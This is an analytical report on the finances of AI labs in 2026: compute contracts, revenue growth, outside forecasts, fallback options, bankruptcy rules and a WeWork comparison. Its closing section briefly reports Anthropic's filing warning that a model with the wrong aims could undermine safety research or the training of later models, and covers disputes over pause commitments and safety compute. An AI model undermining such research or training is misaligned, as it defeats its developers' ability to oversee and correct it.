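Amodei used a simplified example to explain how errors in forecasting demand affect profit. A lab spends $100bn a year on compute, half for customers and half for research. The customer half supports $150bn of revenue, so the lab makes $50bn before other costs. If demand is weaker than forecast, more of the compute goes to research and profit falls, while stronger demand has the opposite effect. On this view, a lab's profit in any year depends mostly on whether it ordered less compute than its customers wanted.

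Anthropic's results fit that account quite well. Its revenue was $1.72 for every dollar of compute in the third quarter, compared with $1.50 in the example. It made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, after demand had grown faster than it expected. But a profit caused by a shortage of compute may disappear when the new data centres open, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic will earn the same margin on several times as much compute.

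Amodei also said some competitors "have not written down the spreadsheet", meaning they didn't understand the risks they were taking. He named no company and has an obvious interest in making Anthropic look careful. Anthropic has since signed far larger contracts, but for now its cash supports his claim that things would have to go "pretty badly" before it was in financial trouble.

### Outside estimates

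In November 2025, HSBC forecast that OpenAI would need another $207bn in funding by 2030 (Fortune, 2025). The bank expected OpenAI to spend $792bn on cloud and AI infrastructure between late 2025 and 2030, including about $620bn on renting data centres (investingLive, 2025). It forecast that OpenAI's revenue would exceed $213bn in 2030 (investingLive, 2025).

HSBC assumed that ChatGPT would have 3 billion users in 2030 and that 10% of them would pay, according to AllMind AI's *HSBC spies $207B crater in OpenAI's expansion goals*, a machine-written summary. Another 500 million users would add only about $36bn of revenue over the whole period. If 20% of users paid, revenue would rise by about $194bn, nearly enough to cover the $207bn shortfall.

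HSBC's spending estimate is close to the $856bn in OpenAI's July presentation, though the periods differ slightly. The two disagree mainly about revenue, with OpenAI's 2030 forecast about 64% higher than HSBC's. If all of OpenAI's growth came a year late, its 2030 revenue would still be roughly $234bn, more than HSBC expected. HSBC's ordinary forecast is therefore about as bad for OpenAI's current plan as a delay of slightly more than a year.

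HSBC's $207bn shortfall is more comparable to the nearly $150bn OpenAI would still have to raise under its own plan than to OpenAI's $278bn burn. This is because HSBC had already subtracted money OpenAI could call on, including $24bn of undrawn debt and $17.5bn of available cash, and had allowed for a $10bn reserve, according to ITdaily's *OpenAI Needs more than 200 Billion Dollars by 2030*. HSBC made its estimate before OpenAI raised $122bn in March 2026, so OpenAI has since raised much of the money HSBC thought it needed. OpenAI's spending and revenue forecasts have also changed, so the $207bn is a poor guide to what it needs now.

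PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated that Anthropic would need revenue of $345bn to $450bn in 2030 to justify its May valuation of $965bn. It would also need a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of delivering the product) of 40% to 50%. To reach that revenue, Anthropic would have to grow by about 52% to 63% a year from its third-quarter level, compared with 28% to 36% to cover the signed contracts.

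PitchBook's figure is higher because shareholders need a return on their investment as well as a company that can pay its bills. Anthropic could have revenue of $225bn in 2030, pay every supplier on time and still be worth much less than the valuation at which investors bought shares. PitchBook estimated that a gross margin below 35% would reduce the company's fair value by 70% to 81%. A fall that large would make raising money much more expensive, though it would not change what Anthropic owes.

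In September 2025, the consulting firm Bain estimated that the AI industry would need about $2tn of annual revenue by 2030 to pay for enough computing power to meet expected demand, and that it would fall $800bn short. Bain assumed that construction would cost about $500bn a year and that companies could sustainably spend a quarter of their revenue on it. Two months later, the bank JPMorgan asked a narrower question, how much revenue would give investors a 10% return on AI spending through 2030, and estimated about $650bn a year.

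Amodei's figures are closer to Bain's. He told Patel that a gigawatt of compute costs roughly $10bn to $15bn a year. Bain expected the world to need about 200 gigawatts by 2030, which would cost $2tn to $3tn a year at that price.

OpenAI's forecast and PitchBook's range for Anthropic total $695bn to $800bn in 2030. The two labs' combined revenue would be more than JPMorgan estimated the whole industry would need, but less than half of Bain's estimate. Adding up revenue across the industry can count the same money twice. If a customer pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Amazon $58 of it for compute, the two companies report $158 of revenue between them, but only $100 came from the customer.

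## Is that pace of growth attainable?

Anthropic can probably grow fast enough to pay for the compute it has signed for. Its annualised revenue reached $81bn by the end of October 2026, and it needs $89bn to $97bn over the year to September 2027. OpenAI's target is harder to reach, because it plans to triple its revenue in 2027. Both labs rely on customers who can cut their spending at short notice, in a market where prices are falling.

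### Where the revenue comes from

OpenAI earns about half of its revenue from businesses and half from consumers. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in November that business revenue had doubled between the second and third quarters while consumer revenue had risen 20% (孙, 2026, *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*). Total revenue rose from about $6.7bn to $10bn over the same period (凤凰网, 2026, *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%*). These figures are consistent with third-quarter revenue of about $4.9bn from businesses and $5.1bn from consumers.

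Anthropic breaks down its revenue by payment type rather than customer type. It earned $26.3bn from usage fees and $6.9bn from subscriptions in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. We subtracted the first-half figures that Kahn reported to get the third-quarter split in the table. For OpenAI's advertising revenue, the table shows a quarter of the $1bn annualised figure that the company reported for August.

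| Source of revenue | Third quarter of 2026, $bn | Share of the lab's revenue | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: businesses | about 4.9 | 49% | Doubled in a quarter |
| OpenAI: consumer subscriptions | about 4.8 | 48% | About 20% in a quarter |
| OpenAI: advertising | about 0.25 | 2.5% | Began in February 2026 |
| Anthropic: usage fees | 13.2 | 78% | As much as in the whole first half |
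| Anthropic: subscriptions | 3.7 | 22% | Slightly more than in the whole first half |

OpenAI had about 100 million paying users by the end of September, 22 million more than three months earlier. That is a rise of about 28%, so the average subscriber was probably paying less than before. OpenAI also gained 200 million free users in the quarter, but at the August rate, advertising earns less than $1 a year for each free user. Advertising revenue would have to grow many times over to add much to the total.

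OpenAI's forecast for 2027 therefore depends mainly on businesses. If consumer revenue kept growing at 20% a quarter, it would reach about $39bn that year, and businesses would have to supply the other $66bn of the planned $105bn. Their spending would need to grow by about 41% a quarter for four quarters in a row. It grew much faster than that in the third quarter of 2026, but that was only one quarter, and it started from a lower level.

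OpenAI's overall growth has been uneven. Its revenue rose only 18% in the second quarter, according to 21世纪经济报道's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026). The 2027 forecast requires growth of about 32% a quarter, which matches its average over the second and third quarters of 2026.

### Is Anthropic's growth running out?

Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. The table shows its annualised revenue over a longer period, using figures from Anthropic (2025), Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* and Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026).

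| Period | Annualised revenue, $bn | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to August 2025 | 1 to 5 | 22% |
| August to December 2025 | 5 to 9 | 16% |
| December 2025 to late May 2026 | 9 to 47 | 39% |
| Late May to October 2026 | 47 to 81 | 11% |

Growth also slowed in late 2025 and then more than doubled, so one weak period doesn't establish a trend. Mowshowitz blamed the weak third quarter on Anthropic's models losing ground to OpenAI's, and expected growth to pick up again. Annualised revenue then rose 14% in October, which supports his view.

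A single month is weak evidence, however. Anthropic calculates the usage part of its annualised revenue by multiplying the last 28 days of fees by 13, so one busy month can raise the figure a lot. Ehsan also reported that Anthropic warned investors its growth would slow, possibly sharply.

If the growth rate kept falling by two-thirds every quarter, as it did between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue would level off at about $84bn a year. Revenue in the year to September 2027 would be about $82bn, $7bn to $15bn less than the company needs. The shortfall would be much larger after that, when it needs $136bn to $161bn a year. This path is unlikely because October's result already put annualised revenue close to $84bn.

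### How dependable are the customers?

Anthropic's net revenue retention is very high, at about 900%, meaning that existing customers are spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. PitchBook had estimated 140% in June, before the company published its accounts.

If the 900% retention figure applies to quarterly revenue, customers from a year earlier accounted for about $12.4bn of Anthropic's $17bn third-quarter revenue. But the figure doesn't measure how many customers left. If 30 of 100 equal customers had cancelled and the other 70 had increased their spending 13-fold, retention would still be about 900%. OpenAI has not published a comparable figure.

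High retention also doesn't guarantee future sales, since many customers can leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had contracted to buy $13.8bn of services that it had yet to deliver, up from $10.8bn in June. That is less than 11 weeks of sales at the third quarter's rate, and about a fifth of the roughly $70bn in commitments that Anthropic must pay within a year.

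Anthropic has tried to reduce the mismatch by offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with fixed minimum spending. But in *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*, the research firm Forrester advised buyers to resist long-term contracts and said that some organisations had already pulled back because of usage costs.

Anthropic depends less on its largest customers than it used to. Two customers each supplied 12% of its revenue in 2025, according to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. No customer supplied more than 10% in the first nine months of 2026. The top five supplied about 25% in that period, but 21% in the third quarter. All other customers supplied $13.4bn that quarter, more than Anthropic's total revenue in the second.

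The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year also rose from about 950 to 11,900 in twelve months, and these customers supplied 74% of revenue. A few cancellations would therefore do limited damage, but a recession or a better model from a competitor could lead thousands of customers to cut spending at the same time.

Nolan noted that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also compete with Anthropic. Google sells its own Gemini models on the same platform as Claude. It could promote Gemini more heavily, but that would risk losing its share of Claude sales and hurting a company in which it owns a large stake. The danger to Anthropic's revenue would increase if Gemini became good enough to replace Claude for most customers.

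### What falling prices do to revenue

Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. If a lab's average price fell that quickly, its customers would have to use about 13 times as much AI each year as the year before for its revenue to stay the same.

The table compares that rate with two slower ones. The growth targets are OpenAI's plan for 2027 and the upper rate Anthropic needs to cover its signed contracts.

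| Fall in average price over a year | Usage needed for level revenue | Usage needed for 36% growth | Usage needed to triple revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1.15 times | 1.6 times | 3.4 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 2.7 times | 6 times |
| 92% (13-fold) | 13 times | 18 times | 39 times |

Anthropic's results are much closer to the first row. Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600m, from what would have been about $17.6bn. That is equivalent to prices falling 3.4% in a quarter, or 13% a year at that pace. At Epoch AI's rate, prices would fall 47% every quarter. The $600m probably excludes revenue lost when customers switched to Anthropic's cheaper models, so the average price may have fallen further.

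The two rates differ mainly because Epoch AI holds AI quality constant, whereas customers keep moving to better models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026).

Suppose a lab charges $1 for a task that needs its best model. A year later, it charges about 8 cents for the same task, but it has a better model that again costs $1 per task. If 80% of tasks move to the new model, the average price is about 82 cents, and usage has to rise 23% to keep revenue level. If 20% move, the average price drops to about 26 cents, and usage has to nearly quadruple.

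Anthropic has held its highest prices. Labs charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) listed Claude Mythos 5 at $50 per million tokens in July, and Anthropic charged the same for output from Fable 5.1 in the autumn. But the price of its Opus models, one tier down, fell from $25 to $20.

Even these prices are a poor guide to what a customer spends. PitchBook pointed out that an AI agent plans, acts, checks and tries again, often dozens of times, so a task's cost depends heavily on how often the agent fails. Agents can increase usage enormously without adding customers, but a more reliable agent could finish the same job with fewer tokens and bring the lab less revenue.

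A lab can lose revenue when customers switch to its cheaper models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 4 September and GPT-6.1 Sol on 30 September. In OpenAI's tests, Sol matched Astra on a set of complex software tasks at about a fifth of the cost per task. If customers moved half of their Astra work to Sol at that cost, OpenAI's total revenue from the work would fall by 40% unless usage rose.

OpenAI grew in the third quarter despite what The Straits Times called aggressive price cuts, which is good evidence that lower prices can attract enough new work to make up for the lost revenue. But Sol went on sale on the last day of the quarter, so the results don't reflect its effect.

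### Competition and open-weight models

The labs can charge high prices only while their models are clearly better than cheaper ones. Some of the cheapest are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Several companies can therefore offer the same model without having to recover the cost of creating it.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. Fireworks, an American company that runs models for others, offers it on servers in the United States and doesn't keep customers' data. For businesses worried about where their data goes, that removes one common objection to using Chinese models.

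The coding company Cursor has built its own model, Composer 2.5, on an earlier version of Kimi. Some investors have guessed that Cursor was one of the two customers that each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. If they are right, one of Anthropic's largest customers can now replace some of what it buys from Anthropic with its own model.

Anthropic also turns customers into rivals by entering their markets. Sacra, citing Forbes, reported that the legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product.

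PitchBook argued in June that Anthropic was well protected against such losses. It estimated that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to 12 months, but said customers are slow to replace a tool they have built into their software and compliance systems.

Events since then suggest that this protection is weaker than PitchBook thought. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that in April, Anthropic overtook OpenAI in business customers for the first time. By the third quarter, OpenAI's business revenue was doubling while Anthropic's growth slowed. Many companies use both labs and shift work between them as new models appear, so they can spend less with one without dropping it entirely.

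Open-weight models have not yet stopped either lab from growing, since both increased their revenue by nearly half in the third quarter. These models probably limit prices for routine work more than they draw away the most demanding customers. The labs therefore have to keep spending on research to defend their prices, and a lab that fell a year behind could lose much of its revenue even if total demand for AI kept rising.

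### Is compute holding back sales?

The labs' main answer to doubts about demand is that they have too little compute, not too few customers. If so, revenue should rise as new data centres open, and that revenue will help to pay for the commitments.

Anthropic's purchase of $5.0bn of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter supports this argument. The company's explanation is more credible than a general claim of strong demand, because it appears in a prospectus and accounts for an operating loss the company would rather have avoided.

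The extra compute brought in less revenue than the argument implies. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose by $4.3bn and its revenue rose by $5.4bn, or about $1.25 for each additional dollar of these costs. In the second quarter, its revenue averaged $2.08 per dollar. The high price of short-term compute explains part of the difference, and Anthropic also used some of the new capacity for research.

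Both labs were also cutting prices, although a company with more customers than it can serve would normally raise them. Anthropic may have had to match its competitors or passed on savings from models that cost less to run. OpenAI's deeper cuts are harder to reconcile with a severe shortage of computing capacity. They suggest that it could serve more business customers, or was willing to take capacity from other uses to win them.

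A compute shortage can also be partly a choice. Anthropic used less than a third of its compute to serve customers in the first half of 2026, so it could have served more of them by doing less research, at the risk of falling behind with its next model.

The evidence is good enough to conclude that Anthropic was short of compute in mid-2026, but it does much less to justify the payments due from late 2027 to 2030, which average three times the company's current compute bill.

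### Have other companies grown this fast?

A few large companies have grown about as fast as Anthropic needs to. The table uses revenue from Apple's, Amazon's and Nvidia's annual reports, starting when each was close to Anthropic's current size.

| Company | Starting revenue, $bn | Later revenue, $bn | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2012 to 2016 | 61 | 136 | 22% |
| Apple, fiscal 2010 to 2014 | 65 | 183 | 29% |
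| Nvidia, fiscal 2024 to 2025 | 61 | 131 | 114% |
| Anthropic, needed to cover signed contracts by 2030 | 68 | 180 to 225 | 28% to 36% |
| OpenAI's plan, 2026 to 2030 | 35 | 350 | 78% |

Apple's growth after the iPhone became a mass-market product would have been just enough to meet Anthropic's lower target. Nvidia grew much faster, but it sold chips to the companies building AI data centres. Its sales are evidence of how much those companies were willing to spend, but not of how much AI users will eventually pay them.

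OpenAI's plan starts from a smaller base, which makes rapid growth easier at first. Anthropic has already achieved an increase similar to the plan's first step, raising its annualised revenue from $30bn in April 2026 to $81bn in October. The later years are harder, since OpenAI would have to add more than $100bn of revenue in 2030 alone. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's May valuation required growth of 62% to 73% a year from a base of $50bn, and found that no software company had sustained that pace at that size. OpenAI's plan would require an even higher average growth rate over four years.

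Historical comparisons can lead forecasters to underestimate the growth of new technology. Forecasts of Anthropic's sales based on earlier software companies, for example, would have been far too low. By PitchBook's count, Salesforce took about 24 years to reach $30bn of annual revenue, while Anthropic took less than three years to reach the same annualised figure.

### How good were earlier forecasts?

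Forecasts of the labs' revenue have mostly been too low. The table compares them with the latest results or expectations.

| Forecast | Predicted, $bn | Latest figure, $bn |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue in 2025 | 10 | 13.1 |
| OpenAI's revenue in 2026 | about 30 | 35 expected |
| OpenAI's cash burn in 2026 | 25 | 45 expected |
| Anthropic's revenue in 2028 | 70 | 81 annualised in October 2026 |
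| PitchBook's estimate of Anthropic's revenue in 2026 | 35 to 44 | 33.2 in nine months |

If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue only matched the third quarter's, its 2026 total would be about $50bn, well above PitchBook's range. Its annualised revenue passed the company's own projection for 2028 more than a year before 2028 began.

OpenAI's record is less consistent than its annual totals alone would show. Axios noted in June that the company was reportedly missing its internal revenue targets, and its forecast for 2026 improved because of the rebound that followed. The fourth quarter isn't over, and to reach $35bn for the year, OpenAI needs about $12.6bn in that quarter, a rise of roughly 26%.

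OpenAI has been much worse at forecasting its spending than its revenue. A lab that beats its revenue forecast by $5bn but exceeds its planned cash burn by $20bn needs more money from investors than it planned. OpenAI could therefore meet its revenue forecast of $105bn for 2027 and still have a larger funding gap than it expects.

These forecasts also cover only two years, in which models improved quickly and demand for AI rose across the economy. They have not yet been tested by a recession or a long period without better models. Anthropic's projection for 2028 was much too low, which is encouraging for its creditors, but it also means the company could not predict its revenue even roughly over the period for which it was signing contracts.

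## What can a lab do if revenue falls behind?

A lab whose revenue falls short can buy less compute, charge customers more or raise money on worse terms. It would still be bound by any take-or-pay contract unless the supplier or a bankruptcy court released it. US bankruptcy law limits what a lab would owe on its leased buildings, but not on its chips or cloud services.

The options below run roughly from the cheapest to the most costly. The amounts are examples, which the rest of the section explains.

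| Option | Cash saved or raised | How soon | If the lab has take-or-pay contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign fewer contracts | OpenAI: perhaps $126bn by 2030 | After 12 to 18 months | Helps only with compute not yet signed for |
| Cancel on notice | Anthropic and xAI: up to $37bn a year | From mid-2027 | Closed |
| Resell capacity | $7.7bn a year per gigawatt, at a 30% discount | Months | Open if the supplier allows it |
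| Drop projects | OpenAI's Sora: $0.4bn to $5.5bn a year | Weeks | Frees compute but little cash |
| Raise prices by 10% | OpenAI: up to $5bn a year | Weeks to months | Open, but riskier |
| Borrow | xAI: $5bn | Weeks to months | Open |
| Sell shares cheaply | OpenAI: $100bn for a sixth of the company at $500bn | Months | Open |
| Merge | Whatever the buyer can spare | Days to more than a year | Open, but the buyer takes on the contracts |
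| File for bankruptcy | Future payments on rejected contracts | Months | Ends the contract but leaves a claim for damages |

### Buying less compute

A lab can sign fewer new contracts at no immediate cost, but this takes a long time to reduce its bills. Anthropic typically secures compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so if it stopped signing in January 2027, its bills would not drop below planned levels until 2028. OpenAI planned in July to spend $856bn by 2030 and had contracts worth about $730bn by November, leaving perhaps $126bn that it could still cut. This estimate is rough because some of the contracts run beyond 2030 and the total excludes OpenAI's chip deals.

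OpenAI has already scaled back its expansion plans at least once. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Oracle had dropped a plan to expand their data centre in Abilene, Texas, after long talks about financing and OpenAI's changing needs.

Anthropic's right to cancel its xAI contracts is more valuable. If Anthropic gave notice at the first opportunity, its payments of $3.1bn a month would end around July 2027, and it would avoid roughly $92bn of the $120.5bn maximum. It would also lose the compute, so cancelling makes sense only if the chips are idle or cheaper ones are ready.

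A lab with capacity it can't use or cancel can try to rent it out, as xAI does to Anthropic. A gigawatt costs about $11bn a year, so a lab that found a tenant at a 30% discount would recover $7.7bn and lose $3.3bn. The discount could be much larger, because when one lab has spare chips, its competitors probably do too. Cloud companies also often restrict resale. A lab that can't resell raw capacity can still sell more use of its own models at a discount, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do by halving their prices for jobs that can wait up to a day.

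### Dropping projects and raising prices

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, its video generator. Press estimates of Sora's running cost ranged from about $1m to $15m a day, or $0.4bn to $5.5bn a year. The highest estimate is about an eighth of the $45bn that OpenAI expects to burn in 2026. If OpenAI had already promised to pay for the chips Sora used, closing it freed the chips for other products but saved little cash. Disney also dropped a Sora-linked plan to invest $1bn in OpenAI.

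A lab can save cash by cutting staff and marketing, whatever its compute contracts require. OpenAI's July plan implies about $60bn a year of costs outside compute, so cutting those costs by 10% would save about $6bn a year, less severance pay.

A lab can raise prices quickly, but customers may then use less. If OpenAI raised all its prices by 10% and kept every customer's usage unchanged, it would gain about $5bn a year on September's annualised revenue of $50bn. Suppose that serving customers costs 40 cents per dollar of sales at the old prices. If a lab can cut its compute spending in line with usage, the price rise increases profit unless usage falls by more than 14%. If its compute payments are fixed, that threshold drops to 9%, because the lab saves nothing when usage falls.

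Advertising can bring in money from people who would never pay for a subscription. At August's rate, though, a year of OpenAI's advertising revenue would cover only about eight days of its 2026 cash burn.

### Raising money on worse terms

xAI borrowed $5bn in the summer of 2025, most of it at 12.5% interest, when it was burning about $1bn a month. The loan bought it about five months and added roughly $600m a year to its costs. If OpenAI borrowed $20bn at the same rate, it would cover six months of its forecast burn for 2027 and pay $2.5bn a year in interest. Borrowing suits a lab that expects its revenue to arrive a few months late. A lab with a lasting shortfall would only be adding another fixed payment.

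A lab can sell shares at a lower valuation, which raises money without adding fixed payments. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, raised $800m in 2022 at a valuation of $6.7bn, down from $45.6bn a year earlier. Investors received about 12% of the company for that money, compared with less than 2% at the earlier valuation. Klarna listed in 2025 at about $15bn, so a company can survive even a very large cut. Early investors sometimes have contracts that give them extra shares after such a cut, which further reduces the stakes of staff and founders.

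A listed lab can find buyers for new shares more easily, though not always immediately. Once a company has been public for a year, US rules let it use a short registration form and sell new shares within days. Until late 2027, Anthropic would have to file another full prospectus to sell more shares. Banks also usually ask a newly listed company not to sell more shares for several months.

A lab can also merge with a company that has cash. In February 2026, SpaceX bought xAI with its own shares, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1tn and xAI at $250bn. Bloomberg reported that xAI had used up $7.8bn of cash in the first nine months of 2025. SpaceX made about $8bn that year before interest, tax and depreciation, according to Reuters. The merger gave xAI a profitable parent but didn't raise any money itself. SpaceX then raised money by listing its shares in June.

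Other labs would find a merger harder. Musk controlled both companies, so they could agree quickly. Few companies could afford to buy OpenAI for close to $1.25tn, and competition authorities would probably object if Microsoft, Google or Amazon tried. The buyer would also take on OpenAI's compute contracts.

A buyer can avoid taking on a lab's contracts by hiring its staff and licensing its models, as Microsoft did with Inflection in 2024 for about $650m. The lab must then pay its bills without the staff who could have earned the money to cover them.

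### What bankruptcy would change

A lab in difficulty can't safely skip one supplier's bill and keep paying the rest. Anthropic warned investors that missing some payments could put it in default on other agreements, force it to repay debts early and threaten its access to compute, as Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. At that point it might seek protection under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises:

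1. The filing stops most creditors from collecting old debts or seizing property.
2. The company can ask the court to let it borrow new money that ranks ahead of much of its existing debt.
3. It chooses which leases and unfinished contracts to keep. To keep one, it must make good any missed payments and accept the whole contract.
4. It can reject the others with the court's approval. The law treats rejection as a breach, so the supplier gets a claim for damages but usually has to share what is available with other unsecured creditors.
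5. Creditors vote on a plan for paying the claims, and the court decides whether to confirm it.

Congress capped landlords' claims in bankruptcy so that one long lease could not take up most of the money available to other creditors. A landlord can claim overdue rent, plus future rent for one year or 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, up to three years. The table applies the cap to a building that rents for $1bn a year.

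| Years left on the lease | Rent still to come, $bn | Largest claim for future rent, $bn |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 3.0 |
| 15 | 15 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.0 |

If Anthropic rejected its $19bn Kentucky lease in bankruptcy at the start of the 20-year term, the landlord could claim about $2.9bn. It would collect less than that if unsecured creditors were not paid in full.

The cap almost certainly does not cover chip leases, because it applies to "a lease of real property", meaning land and buildings, and chips are equipment. If a lab rejected the five-year, $35bn chip lease in the earlier example after one year, the owner would still have $28.9bn to recover. If the chips had lost 30% of their value, the owner could sell them for $24.5bn and claim the remaining $4.4bn from the lab. If they had lost half, the sale would raise $17.5bn and the claim would be $11.4bn.

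A court might also decide that a chip lease is really a loan. Under US commercial law, a lease that the customer can't cancel counts as a secured loan if it lasts at least as long as the equipment's remaining useful life. Michael Burry's claim that AI chips last only two or three years would help a bankrupt lab argue that its five-year lease was a loan. The lab might then keep the chips by paying the owner their current value over time, and treat the rest of what it owed as unsecured debt. The argument is much weaker if the chips last six years.

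Cloud contracts also fall outside the cap, because the customer buys a service. The supplier could claim its lost payments, probably after subtracting its savings and whatever it earned from reselling the capacity, though it might dispute the subtraction. In natural gas disputes, US courts have often treated paying a take-or-pay minimum as one of two ways to fulfil the contract, rather than as damages, so the seller didn't have to deduct its resale income. It is uncertain how a bankruptcy court would apply that reasoning to computing capacity.

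The cap therefore does not apply to $437bn of Anthropic's commitments, which consists of the Broadcom leases and the minimums for its three cloud suppliers. Contracts that combine a building with power, cooling and equipment are harder to classify, because a judge would have to decide how much of the payment is rent for property.

A lab in bankruptcy also needs compute to keep earning money. The law generally stops a supplier from ending a contract just because its customer has filed for bankruptcy, provided the customer pays for what it uses after filing. But the law doesn't force anyone to keep lending, so Broadcom could probably refuse to accept more of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent, and Amazon could probably close its credit facility.

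In bankruptcy, a company can usually put off equipment rent for only the first 60 days, which would defer about $1.4bn for a gigawatt of chips. It must generally keep paying rent on its buildings and decide within 120 days whether to keep them, or 210 if the court grants an extension. Customers who pay by usage can leave during this time, and staff who hold the lab's shares have little reason to stay.

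A lab may gain more from the threat of bankruptcy than from filing for it. A supplier that expects to recover 30 cents on the dollar in bankruptcy should be willing to accept lower payments over a longer period. The labs' largest suppliers also own shares in them, which a bankruptcy could make worthless.

### WeWork, and where the likeness ends

WeWork rented office buildings on leases that averaged about 15 years and let out desks and rooms on short contracts. When it tried to go public in 2019, it had $47.2bn of future lease payments and $4.0bn of contracted sales.

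The table compares WeWork in June 2019 with Anthropic in autumn 2026. Annualised revenue is based on the first half of 2019 for WeWork and the third quarter of 2026 for Anthropic. Anthropic's cash includes its undrawn credit line and the money from its share sale.

| | WeWork | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Committed payments, $bn | 47.2 | 900.9 |
| Annualised revenue, $bn | 3.1 | 68 |
| Commitments divided by annualised revenue | 15 | 13 |
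| Contracted future sales, $bn | 4.0 | 13.8 |
| Commitments divided by contracted sales | 12 | 65 |
| Cash available, $bn | 2.5 | 264 |
| Cash as a share of commitments | 5% | 29% |

Anthropic's commitments are about as large relative to its revenue as WeWork's were, and its customers have promised it much less. But it has far more cash, and its business already covers its current compute bill. OpenAI's contracts are worth about 18 times its annualised third-quarter revenue, so it is more exposed than WeWork was on that measure.

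Investors valued WeWork at $47bn in January 2019. They balked at its losses and governance when they read its prospectus, and WeWork withdrew its planned listing in September. SoftBank rescued it the next month at a valuation of about $8bn. The pandemic emptied its offices, but WeWork still owed rent on them. Revenue was $3.2bn in 2022, slightly less than in 2019, and by the second quarter of 2023 WeWork was spending 74% of its revenue on rent.

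WeWork filed for bankruptcy in November 2023 and emerged in June 2024. It rejected more than 170 leases and renegotiated about 190 others, which cut its future rent by more than $12bn, or over half. It also eliminated about $4bn of debt, and its shareholders lost their entire investment. Many landlords preferred a lower rent to an empty building, which suggests a lab could win concessions if its suppliers had no other buyers.

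A lab would have a harder time in court than WeWork did. WeWork's leases were for property, so the cap limited its landlords' claims. WeWork also usually signed each lease through a separate subsidiary, so many landlords had only a limited claim on the parent company. Anthropic, by contrast, has itself promised to pay several of its largest suppliers.

The labs have some advantages over WeWork. WeWork resold office space that customers could rent from many other companies, so it had little power to raise prices. A lab turns compute into a product that few others can match, at least until competitors catch up. Anthropic's revenue has also grown much faster than WeWork's did. But an office is still useful after 15 years, while a lab has to replace its chips several times in that time.

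After its stock market listing failed, WeWork avoided bankruptcy for four years, mainly because SoftBank kept funding it. OpenAI's bills are too large for one investor to cover.

### Does financial pressure change safety decisions?

A lab with fixed bills has a reason to release models sooner and spend less time testing them. Anthropic's commitments come due at about $8bn every six weeks, whether or not it has a new model to sell. It is harder to establish whether financial pressure has changed the labs' decisions.

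Anthropic described the conflict to its investors. Mills reported that the company said its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their capabilities may advance "more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is evidence that the conflict exists but not that Anthropic has compromised safety because of it.

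Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and increasingly does its research, including safety research. Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that a model with the wrong aims could undermine that work or the training of later models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is to automate AI research, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. If he is right, slowing that research to make it safer would also risk the revenue needed to pay for its compute.

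The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a public statement criticising Anthropic on 18 November 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading. The signatories said that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Center accused Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropping its commitments to pause on its own, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included Nobel laureates, safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible.

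The strongest of these charges concerns Anthropic's commitments to pause, because it rests on a change the company made to its written policy in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, argued at the time that a pause by one company would not help if competitors carried on. Fortune (2026) reported that by June Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced labs in different countries stopped under the same conditions. But Anthropic's operations generated cash in the first half of 2026, so competition explains the change better than a funding shortage does.

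In 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured to a team working on the control of very capable AI. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and said the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. He also said that OpenAI had given products priority over safety.

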